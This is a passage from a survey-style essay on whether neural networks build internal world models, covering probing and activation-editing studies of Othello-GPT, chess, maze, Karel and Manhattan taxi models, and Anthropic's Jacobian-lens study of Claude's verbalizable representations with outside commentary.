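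Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the direction for that piece on that square from its internal state. He then sampled five moves and checked whether they were legal on a board without the piece. Before the edit, only 40.5% were legal, mainly because the network often moved the missing piece. After the edit, 92.0% were legal. The edit also unintentionally made other pawns less distinct in the probe's output.

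Human players also differ in skill. Karvonen found that a linear probe could distinguish strong players from weak ones with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. He then added a direction for skill to the activations. In games that began with 20 random moves, this raised the network's win rate against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%. One possible explanation he gives is that the network predicts weak players' moves after a random opening, and the edit counteracts this. The move records don't include players' skill, and it can't be derived from the rules of chess, so this result goes beyond tracking the board. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) has since introduced a benchmark of ten million games for tracking exact positions.

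In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) studied mazes of up to seven by seven cells. Their networks received each maze as a text list of connected pairs of cells, with a semicolon after each pair, followed by the start and the goal, and had to write out the path. Some attention heads in the first layer copied information about each pair to the semicolon after it. The team used sparse autoencoders to find features for individual connections at those semicolons. When they changed these features, the network wrote paths as if a passage had opened or closed.

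Some of the same researchers had earlier tried and failed to edit maze networks with linear probes. Spies and colleagues offer an explanation based on one of their two networks, in which each maze connection had two features, one specific to it and one shared by all semicolons. Editing along a probe's single direction would have disturbed the shared feature as well. If they are right, a failed edit does not show that a network does not use the information, because the edit may have used a slightly wrong direction.

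Switching a connection on worked better than switching one off. The networks still produced sensible paths when more connections were switched on than any training maze had contained, although they failed when they received the same mazes as text. This suggests that the networks struggled to process the longer text but could find a path once the map was in place.

### What the model learned and what the probe learned

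Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, studied how much of a probe's success comes from the model, without editing activations. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 500,000 random programs in Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around a grid. Each program followed five examples of the grid before and after running it. The training text never included the states in between.

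Given new examples, the trained model wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time. As it wrote each instruction, probes were used to predict where the robot would be at that point, which way it would be facing and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. An MLP probe with one hidden layer scored 79.1%, averaged over the three properties.

This could have an uninteresting explanation. The activations might contain only a list of the instructions so far, and the probe, which was trained on the correct states, might have learned to execute them. The random labels that Hewitt and Liang used as a control would not test this, because they would destroy the step-by-step structure that a probe needs to execute a program. Jin and Rinard instead gave the instructions new meanings. In one version they swapped "turn left" and "turn right", and in the other they changed the meaning of every instruction,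 so that "turn right", for example, meant "move forward". They ran the same programs under the new meanings to get new robot states, then trained new probes to predict those states from the original activations. If the activations contained only a list of instructions, a probe should learn the new meanings about as well as the old.

| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All meanings changed |
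|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did worse with the new meanings, and Jin and Rinard conclude that the model represents something of what its programs do. The evidence shows that such a representation exists better than it shows how much the representation covers. The most powerful probe lost only 6.2 points when every instruction changed its meaning, so it could evidently compute much of the answer itself. That comparison is also slightly uneven, because a robot that mostly turns visits different places from one that mostly moves. Swapping only left and right is fairer because, apart from obstacles, it only mirrors the route. But a probe can easily convert a representation of the original route into its mirror image, so it would do only slightly worse on that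 test even if the model represented the route perfectly.

### A formal definition, applied to Othello-GPT

The definition of a world model that Li and colleagues proposed in 2025 has an exact form, which researchers can check against results like these. Li's team cut the network at some layer and write it as f = f₂ ∘ f₁, where f₁ takes the input to the activations at that layer and f₂ takes those activations to the output. The activations contain a world model M if there are two simple functions, φ₁ and g, such that

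φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

Here α is the process that turns the world into data. The equation means that simplifying the world directly gives the same result as recording the world as data, running the network on that data and reading the answer from the network's activations.

| Symbol | What it stands for | In Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| W | The world | A game in progress |
| α | The process that turns W into data | Writing down the moves |
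| X | The input | The list of moves so far |
| Z | The activations at the cut | The residual stream at a middle layer |
| M | The world model | 64 squares, each mine, theirs or empty |
| φ₁ | A simple function from W to M | Looking at the board and noting each square |
| g | A simple function from Z to M | The linear probe |
| Y | The output | A score for each possible next move |

Othello-GPT satisfies the equation to a good approximation with a linear probe that is about 99% accurate. But a network can satisfy the equation for trivial reasons, so the definition adds other conditions.

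A world model must first be learned, so information that can be read directly from the input does not count. By this standard, Othello-GPT has learned the colours of the discs but not which squares are occupied, because a linear function of the move list gives the occupied squares.

A representation of the world is *emergent* only if no simple function could recover it from the model's output. This excludes cases where the task is to report the state of the world. Othello-GPT's task is to predict a legal move, and many boards allow the same set of legal moves, so its output does not fully describe the board.

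The model is *causal* if it determines some aspect of the output. Let h pick out that aspect, which here is the set of moves the network treats as legal. There must then be a function φ₂ such that

h ∘ f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g

For Othello-GPT, φ₂ is the rule for legal moves. The editing experiments test whether this equation still holds after a researcher changes the activations, and with an average of 0.12 errors per board, it very nearly does. Li's original edits do not fit the scheme perfectly, because they changed the vector for only the latest move and did so in several layers. Editing one layer also worked, but less well.

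A stronger condition, *causal completeness*, requires M to determine the whole output. Nobody has shown this for Othello-GPT, and Li and colleagues accept that the network also relies on brittle rules of thumb.

The definition deliberately covers only the state of a world, not how actions change it, so Othello-GPT can meet it even if the network contains nothing like the rule for flipping discs. There is slight evidence that the network does contain something like this rule. Nanda's team found directions for the discs that the latest move had flipped, and subtracting one of these also changed the predictions, though less precisely than editing the board state did.

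### One model or many local rules?

How the network works out the board from a list of moves is much less clear. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (jylin04, 2024), an interim report, argues that it applies many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. One neuron responds when a player has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is wrong whenever B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers have to correct it. The rule also applies only in that part of the board, whereas a programmer would write one rule for all squares.

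Other neurons look like detectors for legal moves. By the report's count, 610 are active almost exactly when the board contains one of the patterns that make a particular move legal. Some neurons respond mainly to how many moves have been played, which is useful because corner squares, for example, are never legal in the first few moves. jylin04 does not rule out that the network has also learned a compact algorithm.

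Nanda and colleagues had already found signs of shortcuts. If the network always computed the board before the moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about the thirtieth move, the order was often reversed. By then the board is at least half full and a growing share of the empty squares are legal moves, so a crude rule might predict legal moves well without using the colour of every disc. Editing the board in these late positions still worked, with 0.11 errors against 1.99 for unedited predictions. The network seems to use the board and the shortcuts together.

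Findings like these are evidence that Othello-GPT doesn't use a tidy procedure to compute the state of the board. Some people also conclude that it has no world model, but that doesn't follow. The rule about A4 updates a representation of the board, so there must be a representation for it to update.

It is also unclear what a tidy procedure would look like in a transformer. A person follows a game by updating the board after each move, up to 60 times in a row, but an eight-layer network has only eight sequential steps. It also can't start from the board it computed for the previous move, because that board exists only in the later layers, and the early layers at the next move can't use it. Checking many local conditions in parallel and then correcting the mistakes may be close to the best it can do. Any algorithm spread over parallel hardware will also look like many small local checks,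 so the better test is whether a short description could generate them all. The A4 rule is evidence that none could, but it is only one rule.

Neural networks can learn more than rules of thumb. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that the chess engine Leela Chess Zero internally represents its best future moves, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on these representations. Leela is a transformer, but its developers built it to play chess well, not to continue text, so the finding does not carry over directly to Othello-GPT.

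The dispute matters mainly for reliability. A patchwork of local rules can be accurate where training data were plentiful and still fail in rare situations. Othello-GPT's error rate is only 0.01%, but a short program that applied the rules of Othello would make no errors.

If different networks all learned the same internal representation of Othello, that would be some evidence that they had learned the game's structure rather than an arbitrary collection of tricks. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) looked for such agreement among seven language models of different designs and sizes, including GPT-2, Llama-2 and Mistral, trained on Othello games. After training on enough random games, all seven produced an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Models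 pretrained on ordinary text usually did worse than models trained from scratch.

Yuan and Søgaard fitted a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to another's, then measured how closely the mapped activations matched the second model's. On a scale where 100% means that the vectors point in the same direction, most pairs scored between 70% and 97%. They regard this as considerably stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes provided.

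Yuan and Søgaard compared the activations of models trained on only 20,000 games. After that much training on random games, the models still chose illegal moves between 24% and 38% of the time. If models that play this badly have very similar activations, the similarity cannot show that they represent the board accurately. The models might share something simpler, such as the number of moves so far. Yuan and Søgaard also show examples in which the predicted move's vector is most like that of a neighbouring square. This suggests that the models have picked up some of the board's layout, but the study made no edits, so its results do not show that the models use it.

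### What a closed game leaves untested

Edits to the eight-layer Othello network's activations showed that it uses the board in its middle layers and ignores it in the last two. A probe alone could not have shown this, since it does about equally well in both. The edits also tested how the rest of the network uses the probe's directions. A random change to the activations might change the predictions too, but it would be very unlikely to produce the particular set of moves that becomes legal when D5 turns white. The Othello results are about as good as evidence of use gets, although edits can mislead, for instance by creating activations that no real input would produce.

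These results are this good partly because Othello is convenient to study. Researchers could list every possible state of every square, and the current board and whose turn it is determine which moves are legal. Li wrote in The Gradient that for real language models, researchers know at best a small fraction of the world model they are looking for. Even in Othello, where each square has only three possible states, the labels "mine" and "theirs" were hard to find.

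The network also has only one task, so no one can ask it how many discs Black has or which squares would be legal under a slightly different rule. The experiments show that the network uses its internal board for the task it was trained on, but they cannot show whether it could use the board for anything else. They also do not settle what the internal board is about, since a computer program generated the random games and there was never a physical board for the moves to refer to.

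Li's team could score each edit because they had a program that calculates the legal moves for any board. No such program exists for ordinary language, so researchers have to decide which consequences of an edit to test. For example, if they edit a large model so that it places a landmark in a different city, its answers about nearby restaurants, local time and the language on the street signs should also change.

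## Editing the internal state of large general-purpose models

The rules of Othello determine how an edit to a model's representation of the board should change its next move. For a few questions in ordinary language, the effect of an edit is almost as easy to predict. If a model asked for the capital of the state containing a given city first works out the state, then changing its representation of the state should change the capital it names, and the new answer can be checked in an atlas.

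In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". Inside the model they found features for Texas, although that word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had used Texas as an intermediate step, though the researchers also found a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" operating at the same time.

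That edit tested only one question, so it cannot show whether the model would use the same internal representation to name the state's governor or time zone. In July 2026 Anthropic published a much larger study that bears on this, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), mostly of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues looked for internal representations that a model is poised to put into words, then tested what else the model does with them.

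### The Jacobian lens

Unlike training a probe, the Jacobian lens used in this study requires no labels, because it starts from effects on the model's output. A change to the residual stream vector at one layer and token position passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final vector at that position and later ones. If the change is small enough, the shift is proportional to it, and a table of numbers called a Jacobian describes the relation. Each entry gives how much one number in the final vector changes when one number in the earlier vector increases slightly.

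Gurnee and colleagues averaged this table over 1,000 prompts resembling the text that models are trained on:

J = average of ∂r(t′)/∂h(t), over all prompts and all positions with t′ ≥ t

Here h(t) is the residual stream at the chosen layer and position t, and r(t′) is the residual stream after the last layer, at the same position or a later one. Each layer has its own table. In a single prompt about capitals, a state that represents France might mainly make the model more likely to output "Paris". Averaging over a thousand unrelated prompts should largely cancel out effects like this, leaving the state's general tendency to make the model output "France" at some point.

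To read an activation h, the researchers multiply it by J and then apply the model's own last step:

lens(h) = softmax(U norm(Jh))

U is the table the model uses to turn its final vector into a score for every token, and norm is a rescaling it applies first. The result is a ranked list of words. The calculation also gives every token its own direction in the residual stream, which researchers can add, remove or exchange.

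Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, gives a small example from Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The word "spiders" first appears among the lens's top words at layer 21 and ranks first from layers 22 to 24. At layer 25, words such as "legs" and "claws" replace it. The logit lens, an older method that leaves out J and applies the model's last step directly to the activation, shows "spider" only after layer 26.

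Because the lens has no labels, it cannot learn a property from them as a probe can. But it can miss information that is easy to recover with a probe. Dimofte and colleagues used the lens to choose the activations for their grid probes. For GPT-OSS-20B, the lens's top-ranked direction word matched the correct move only 26.6% of the time, barely above chance and far below their linear probe's 80%. If a word is missing from the lens's output, that is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

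### Swapping Spanish for French

Gurnee's team edited the model by exchanging two of these word directions. Let s be the direction for "Spanish" and f the direction for "French", and suppose that an activation h contains 5 units of s and 1 unit of f. After the swap it should contain 1 unit of s and 5 of f, so

h′ = h − 4s + 4f

The two directions are not usually perpendicular, so the researchers have to calculate the two amounts together. If V is the matrix whose columns are the two directions, and V⁺ is its pseudoinverse, the amounts are c = V⁺h. The edit is h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c), where σ swaps the two entries of c. This doesn't change the part of h that is perpendicular to both directions.

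The researchers gave Claude passages in a language that was obvious from the text but never named, and set it several tasks about each one. They made the same swap at the tokens of the question every time. For a Spanish passage, the results were:

| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
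| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the answers to the direct questions followed the swap on essentially every trial, while the output on the other two tasks hardly changed. The lens showed the language's name about equally often in all three tasks, so whether Claude uses that information depends on the task. Othello-GPT's last two layers also contained a board that a probe could read but the network did not use.

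The first four rows are good evidence that the model uses one internal state for several purposes. An author, a greeting and a currency have little in common except the country or language, and a single edit changed all three correctly. The last two rows show that the model also represents Spanish in some other form that the swap did not change, since it continued to write in Spanish afterward.

Line lengths gave a similar result. To continue a passage with lines of even width, a model must track how many characters it has written. While Claude was doing this, the lens showed no numbers, and an edit that replaced every count in the forties with the matching count in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and Claude answered "46" without the edit and "65" with it. The edit also changed its answer from "F" to "S"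 when it was asked only for the first letter of the number. Results were similar across eleven passages. Claude can evidently put the count into a form it can report and reason with, but it does so only when a task requires it.

### How often the swap works

Swaps worked less consistently overall than the Spanish example suggests. To test two-step reasoning, the team used 50 prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Replacing "spider" with "ant" in Claude's internal state changed its answer from 8 to 6. The team counted a swap as successful if the answer that fit the new concept became the model's first choice. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

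The researchers also tested directly whether one state can serve many tasks. They made the same swap in prompts that ask different things about one subject, such as the capital of France, its language and its continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that replacing "France" with "China" produced "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan". Anthropic argues that if Claude kept separate copies of the country for different questions, a single edit could have changed at most one of these answers. That holds only if the copies lie along different directions, because the researchers made the swap at every token position and across a band of layers.

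In the full test, with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 40%. Doubling its strength raised this to 101, or 53%. Random interference would almost never produce the right capital of the right country, so 40% is far above chance, though the ordinary swap still failed more often than it worked. Countries did best and number words worst, and failures were concentrated in trials where the original word's direction was weak before the swap. To explain the poor results with numbers, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that Claude may handle small numbers in some other way, or that its representation of "three" may not line up with the direction for the word "three".

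Exchanging "spider" for "ant" could also change the answer without any second step of reasoning, if the direction for "spider" happened to contain some of the direction for "8". The team therefore compared swaps of the intermediate word with swaps of the answer itself, starting at different layers. If swapping the intermediate word worked only because its direction contained part of the answer's, both kinds of swap should take effect at the same depth. Swaps of the intermediate word took effect about 17% earlier, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has.

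As another control, the researchers tested whether word directions matter more than the rest of the activation. They use "J-space" to mean whatever a few word directions, usually no more than 25, can reproduce. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in the model's activations. Without using the lens, they built a representation of each unspoken intermediate, such as China, by averaging activations over prompts that implied it and subtracting the average for all the intermediates. They then split each representation into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and swapped each part separately on 90 prompts.

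| What the researchers swapped | Answer changed as intended |
|---|---|
| The two word directions from the lens | 60% |
| The part inside the J-space | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held at its original values | 6% |

The part inside the J-space carried only 10 to 15% of the representation's variance but nearly all of its effect. The last row suggests that the rest worked mainly by causing later layers to write the concept back into the J-space. We should expect some advantage for the J-space part, because the lens selects directions for their effect on output. But the lens selects the "China" direction because it tends to make the model say "China", which doesn't guarantee that the model will use that direction to arrive at "Beijing".

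### Removing the word directions

The team also removed the ten most active word directions at every token position, across a band of layers. They spared any word among the model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid simply blocking its answer. With the widest band, accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero. Claude could still answer multiple-choice questions, judge whether a sentence was grammatical and find answers in a passage about as well as before. Its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when Claude wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

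The results do not fit neatly into the division that Gurnee and colleagues draw between flexible thought, which needs the J-space, and automatic processing, which does not. The summary for general readers lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that do not depend on the J-space, yet scores on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, also fell well below Haiku's. Most of the tasks on which performance held up require the model to choose between given options or copy from a text, while most of those on which it dropped require the model to produce its own words. The ablation spares only the words that Claude is about to produce, not those it will need a little later, so some of the damage may be to word-finding rather than to reasoning.

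The researchers concede that they cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space. They suggest that "automatic" tasks, for a language model, could be defined as those that do not need it. That definition would be reasonable, but it would make the finding that automatic tasks bypass the J-space true by definition.

The researchers also describe limits of the lens. It can name only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. They cannot make sense of some readouts, and they do not know what puts a concept into the J-space. For claims about world models, the most important limit is that the lens yields an unordered collection of words. A readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show that the eight legs belong to the spider. The Othello probes recovered the position of every disc on the board, and nothing in the Claude study is comparable.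 The study's swaps show that the model uses particular concepts correctly, which is some evidence that it also represents how they are related, but the lens cannot display those relations.

### A replication on an open model

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains three responses from outside experts whom Anthropic invited to comment. One is by Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind and helped find the "mine" and "theirs" directions in Othello-GPT. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on Claude because Anthropic does not release its weights, so Nanda and two junior researchers tried them on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, with a lens averaged over only 25 short prompts.

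Some of the results carried over. Swapping word directions changed Qwen's reports, though weakly, and the experiments with several languages worked. On the two-step questions, swapping the intermediate had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better, so the comparison that supports two-step reasoning in Claude did not support it in Qwen. Nanda thinks his questions were too easy. The direction for "Paris" may be roughly the direction for "France" plus a general direction for capital cities, in which case a model could combine "French" and "capital" without "France" as an intermediate step.

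Two of the study's most striking demonstrations did not replicate at all. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. In the other, Claude completed a couplet whose first line ended in "night". The lens showed that it planned to rhyme with "fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" in the model's internal state changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too. Nanda says the failures could be due to mistakes by his team or to Qwen being a weaker model.

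He is still convinced that large models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the lens gives partial access to it. The evidence from Claude is strong enough to make that view reasonable, but his replication does not establish whether other models reason through several steps in the same way.

### Access and felt experience

Gurnee's team took the word "workspace" from global workspace theory, which holds that the human brain has many specialised systems working in parallel and without awareness. According to the theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity that all these systems can access. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, call the J-space a landmark finding in their commentary. They think it clearly meets one of their two conditions for consciousness, that information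 be globally available, and they see early signs of the other, that the system monitor itself. They also list large differences between Claude and people. Claude has no body, no lasting memory of its conversations and, within a single pass through its layers, nothing like the feedback loops that sustain activity in the brain.

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, are more reserved about the workspace. They accept that some of Claude's internal states are available for report and reasoning in a way that most are not, but they are not yet convinced that these states belong to one connected system. For instance, states useful for arithmetic and states useful for creative writing might become available through different mechanisms and have little influence on each other. The lens would find both, because it detects anything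 that promotes future words.

Some evidence suggests shared mechanisms. Gurnee and colleagues identified a small group of attention heads that copy word directions from one token position to another. In one experiment, they added a word's direction to Claude's activations and asked it what thought they had injected. Disabling the top 1% of these heads cut the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while disabling random heads did not reduce it. Butlin and colleagues find this suggestive but inconclusive, because Gurnee's team selected the heads by their average performance, and each head might copy only some of the directions.

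Both commentaries rely on a distinction that the philosopher Ned Block drew in 1995. A state is *access conscious* if it is available for reasoning, speech and the control of action. It is *phenomenally conscious* if being in it feels like something, as being in pain does. The swap experiments concern access, and Anthropic states that they do not reveal whether Claude feels anything.

Dehaene and Naccache expect no separate question about felt experience to remain once science has explained access in enough detail. Butlin's group treat felt experience as a separate question and remain highly uncertain about it, partly because experience may depend on something humans have and Claude lacks, such as living cells. More swaps would not settle this disagreement, since both sides already accept that the information is available to the model.

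### Maps that models build and do not use

The concepts of France and Spanish appeared many times in Claude's training data. A harder test is whether a model can use a structure as flexibly when that structure first appears in a prompt. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* that models often cannot, even when the structure is visible in their activations.

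Lepori's team placed unrelated words on a grid of four by four or five by five squares, or along a line. The model was given only a long sequence of these words, not the layout. For the grids, the team produced the sequence by moving at random from one square to a neighbouring one, and for the lines, they listed random pairs of neighbours. Earlier researchers had found that a model's activations gradually come to reflect such a layout, and Lepori's team confirmed this in four open models: three versions of Gemma 3 and OLMo-2-13B. Among other things, they measured how closely the distance between two words' vectors correlated with the number of steps between the words on the grid. This correlation generally rose as the sequence got longer.

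The team call a representation *inert* in a given context if it is readable but the model does not use it there. In their first test, the model had to name a word that could come next. When the sequence was at the start of the model's own reply and the model only had to continue it, it usually named a valid neighbour. It did much worse when the same sequence was in the user's message and it had to begin a new reply, even though the activations reflected the grid at least as well. The model may not have used the grid even in the first case, since it could do well by recalling which words had followed the current one earlier.

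In the second test, the sequence came with examples of a rule, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. For instance, each example might pair a word with the one two squares below it. Accuracy was mostly poor and reached only about 40% on the four-by-four grid. For rules that moved one square, this is barely better than the 33% a model could get by picking any word it had seen next to the given one. When the researchers wrote out every word's coordinates in the prompt, some models scored above 75%, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. The activations also reflected the grid less faithfully at the words in the examples, where the model needed it to work out the rule, than in the original sequence.

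Lepori's team then tested four 2025 models that reason in writing before they answer: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some did fairly well with words on a line, but accuracy fell sharply on the grids. The two Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when given the coordinates. The researchers could not examine the four models' activations, so they could not tell whether the models lacked a complete map or had one and did not use it. More recent models may do better.

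The evidence that the open models' maps are inert is indirect too, because the team did not edit them. Swapping two words' positions on the grid, like the swap of Spanish and French, would have been a better test. Still, the results complicate Wu's contrast between a system that forms a new map when it receives a new layout and one that keeps the old map. These models form a new map, in that their activations come to mirror the grid, but they then fail to use it.

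The design of transformers may explain this. A model's knowledge of France is stored in its weights, so it can reconstruct that knowledge wherever the word appears. But a word's place on an improvised grid exists only in the activations for the earlier sequence. It may form in layers too late for the early layers to use it when the word next appears. Othello-GPT faces the same constraint when it has to work out each new board without building on the last one. Lepori and colleagues speculate that making the new meanings available to earlier layers, through training or intervention, would partly solve the problem.

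## When a model's behaviour and its internal map disagree

A model with an accurate internal map can still give wrong answers, and someone who sees only the answers may conclude that it has no map. This is roughly what happened with the Manhattan taxi models. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) judged from the models' routes that the models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City." Two years later, Beckmann and colleagues looked inside one of the models, TaxiGPT, and found an accurate map. Both sets of measurements seem sound, and the conclusions conflict less than they appear to because the two teams meant different things by recovering a map.

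### Why legal turns are weak evidence

Vafa's team used records of real taxi rides to represent Manhattan as 4,580 intersections connected by 9,846 streets. They generated three sets of routes: shortest paths, "noisy" shortest paths (on maps with street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic) and random walks. They then trained transformers from scratch on each set.

All three models did very well on the usual tests. Their top-rated next turn was almost always legal, meaning that a street leads that way from the taxi's current intersection. Between 96% and 99% of the complete routes they generated were valid, and 97% of the shortest-path model's routes were the shortest possible.

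Vafa and colleagues use a made-up version of Connect Four to show how little a legality test can prove. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, and a move is illegal only if the column is full. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

A better test examines longer sequences of moves. According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about systems with finitely many states, any two genuinely different states permit different sequences of moves, but the difference may take a long time to appear. For example, two Connect Four boards can allow the same moves for many turns, until a column fills up on one of them. Vafa's team based two tests on this idea.

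The *compression* test uses two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination, so any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other. The researchers sampled continuations from the model after one route and checked whether it also accepted them after the other. They counted a turn as accepted if the model gave it a probability above 1%.

The *distinction* test uses two routes that end in different states, so some continuations are legal after only one of them. Recall is the share of these differences that appear in the model's responses. Precision is the share of the differences in the model's responses that are real.

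| Measure | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated turn is legal (rounded) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Linear probe identifies the intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, 10% random detours | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% random detours | 0% | 0% | 74% |

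For the detours in the last two rows, the researchers replaced some of the model's turns with random legal ones and checked whether it could still complete a valid route. They also tried adversarial detours, which forced the legal turn the model rated lowest. When these replaced 75% of turns, even the random-walk model completed only 51% of routes. Similarly, the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did well on compression and distinction, while the version trained on championship games did badly.

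Vafa's team also drew the map that the random-walk model's routes implied. Their algorithm kept the real intersections and used real streets wherever it could, adding a false street only when a route required one. The resulting map had some streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. To check whether a few random errors could have caused this, the team randomly corrupted turns in valid routes at the model's error rate. The map they drew from these routes was much closer to the real one.

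### The map inside TaxiGPT

TaxiGPT is the random-walk model, the best of the three. The best evidence that it uses its map is the experiment that shifted the taxi's encoded position, which Beckmann's team also ran with controls on 200 scenes. In each scene, the taxi is at an intersection X, one move from its destination D. Another intersection, T, is also one move from D, but the move is in a different direction. At layer 11, they changed the activation h to

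h′ = h + 1.5u_T − 1.5u_X

where u_X and u_T are the directions for the two intersections. TaxiGPT then chose the turn that leads from T to D in 93% of scenes. It never did so without an edit, and only in 8% when the researchers used the directions of random intersections.

They had chosen the layer and the strength of the edit on these 200 scenes, so the 93% is slightly too high. The success rates for TaxiGPT and two smaller models trained on random walks were between 82% and 87% over all eligible scenes, which still leaves little doubt that these models use the encoded position.

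A world model in Gupta and Pruthi's sense must also capture how states change, which here means where each street leads. Beckmann's team trained one probe for each of the eight compass directions to predict, from the current activations, which intersection a turn in that direction would lead to. The probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of their training.

The team also found a separate mechanism, which they call a goal compass, that encodes the direction of the destination and favours turns towards it. When they removed it, more than 99% of TaxiGPT's turns were still legal, but the share of the longest journeys that reached the destination fell from 94% to 23%.

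### How an accurate map produces illegal turns

TaxiGPT has to represent about 4,500 intersections with only 1,600 numbers in its residual stream, so the directions for different intersections have to overlap. Beckmann and colleagues trace most of the model's illegal turns to this overlap, which is known as superposition.

Take the activation at layer 18 and subtract its average to get a vector v. Let u_T now be the direction for the taxi's true intersection and u_L the direction for some other intersection, both of length 1. The strength of the true position signal is w = v · u_T, and everything else in v is a remainder r, perpendicular to u_T. The signal for the other intersection is then

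v · u_L = w cos θ + r · u_L

where θ is the angle between the two directions. The wrong intersection becomes the stronger of the two when

r · u_L > w(1 − cos θ)

So a weak true signal makes mistakes easier. For an intersection with cos θ = 0.38, the remainder has to contribute more than 223 if w is 360, the median the team measured for harmless mistakes. It has to contribute only more than 151 if w is 244, the median for one type of harmful mistake.

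Many mistakes are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions, which the team call affordance packing. If TaxiGPT confuses two such intersections, its next turn will still be legal, and it can use its record of earlier positions to recover its correct position. Harmful mistakes occur when the true intersection's signal is so weak that a less similar intersection has a stronger one. Even when the true intersection has the strongest signal, weaker signals for others can together favour an illegal turn.

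The position signal is weakest when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination. These states make up 0.1% of all states in rides like the training ones, but 5.4% in the rides that Beckmann's team generated to imitate the map-drawing test, and 57% of the illegal turns happen in these states. When the team removed the noise from the position signal just before an illegal turn, the probability of an illegal turn fell by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

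This may also explain why the random errors in Vafa's control damaged the map so little. The control spread errors evenly over the routes, whereas TaxiGPT's errors cluster in unfamiliar conditions, and many are turns that would be legal at some other intersection.

The compression test has a related problem, which is that it apparently measures how well TaxiGPT handles long rides. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, they could decode the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes, so TaxiGPT had encoded that the routes led to the same place. The failures arose later, in the continuations. When the researchers kept the routes the same and moved the destination further away, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167.

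That explanation does not apply to everything Vafa's team tested. They also gave language models puzzles about seating three people, which are too small for the long-ride problem to matter much. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression.

### Strengthening the position signal

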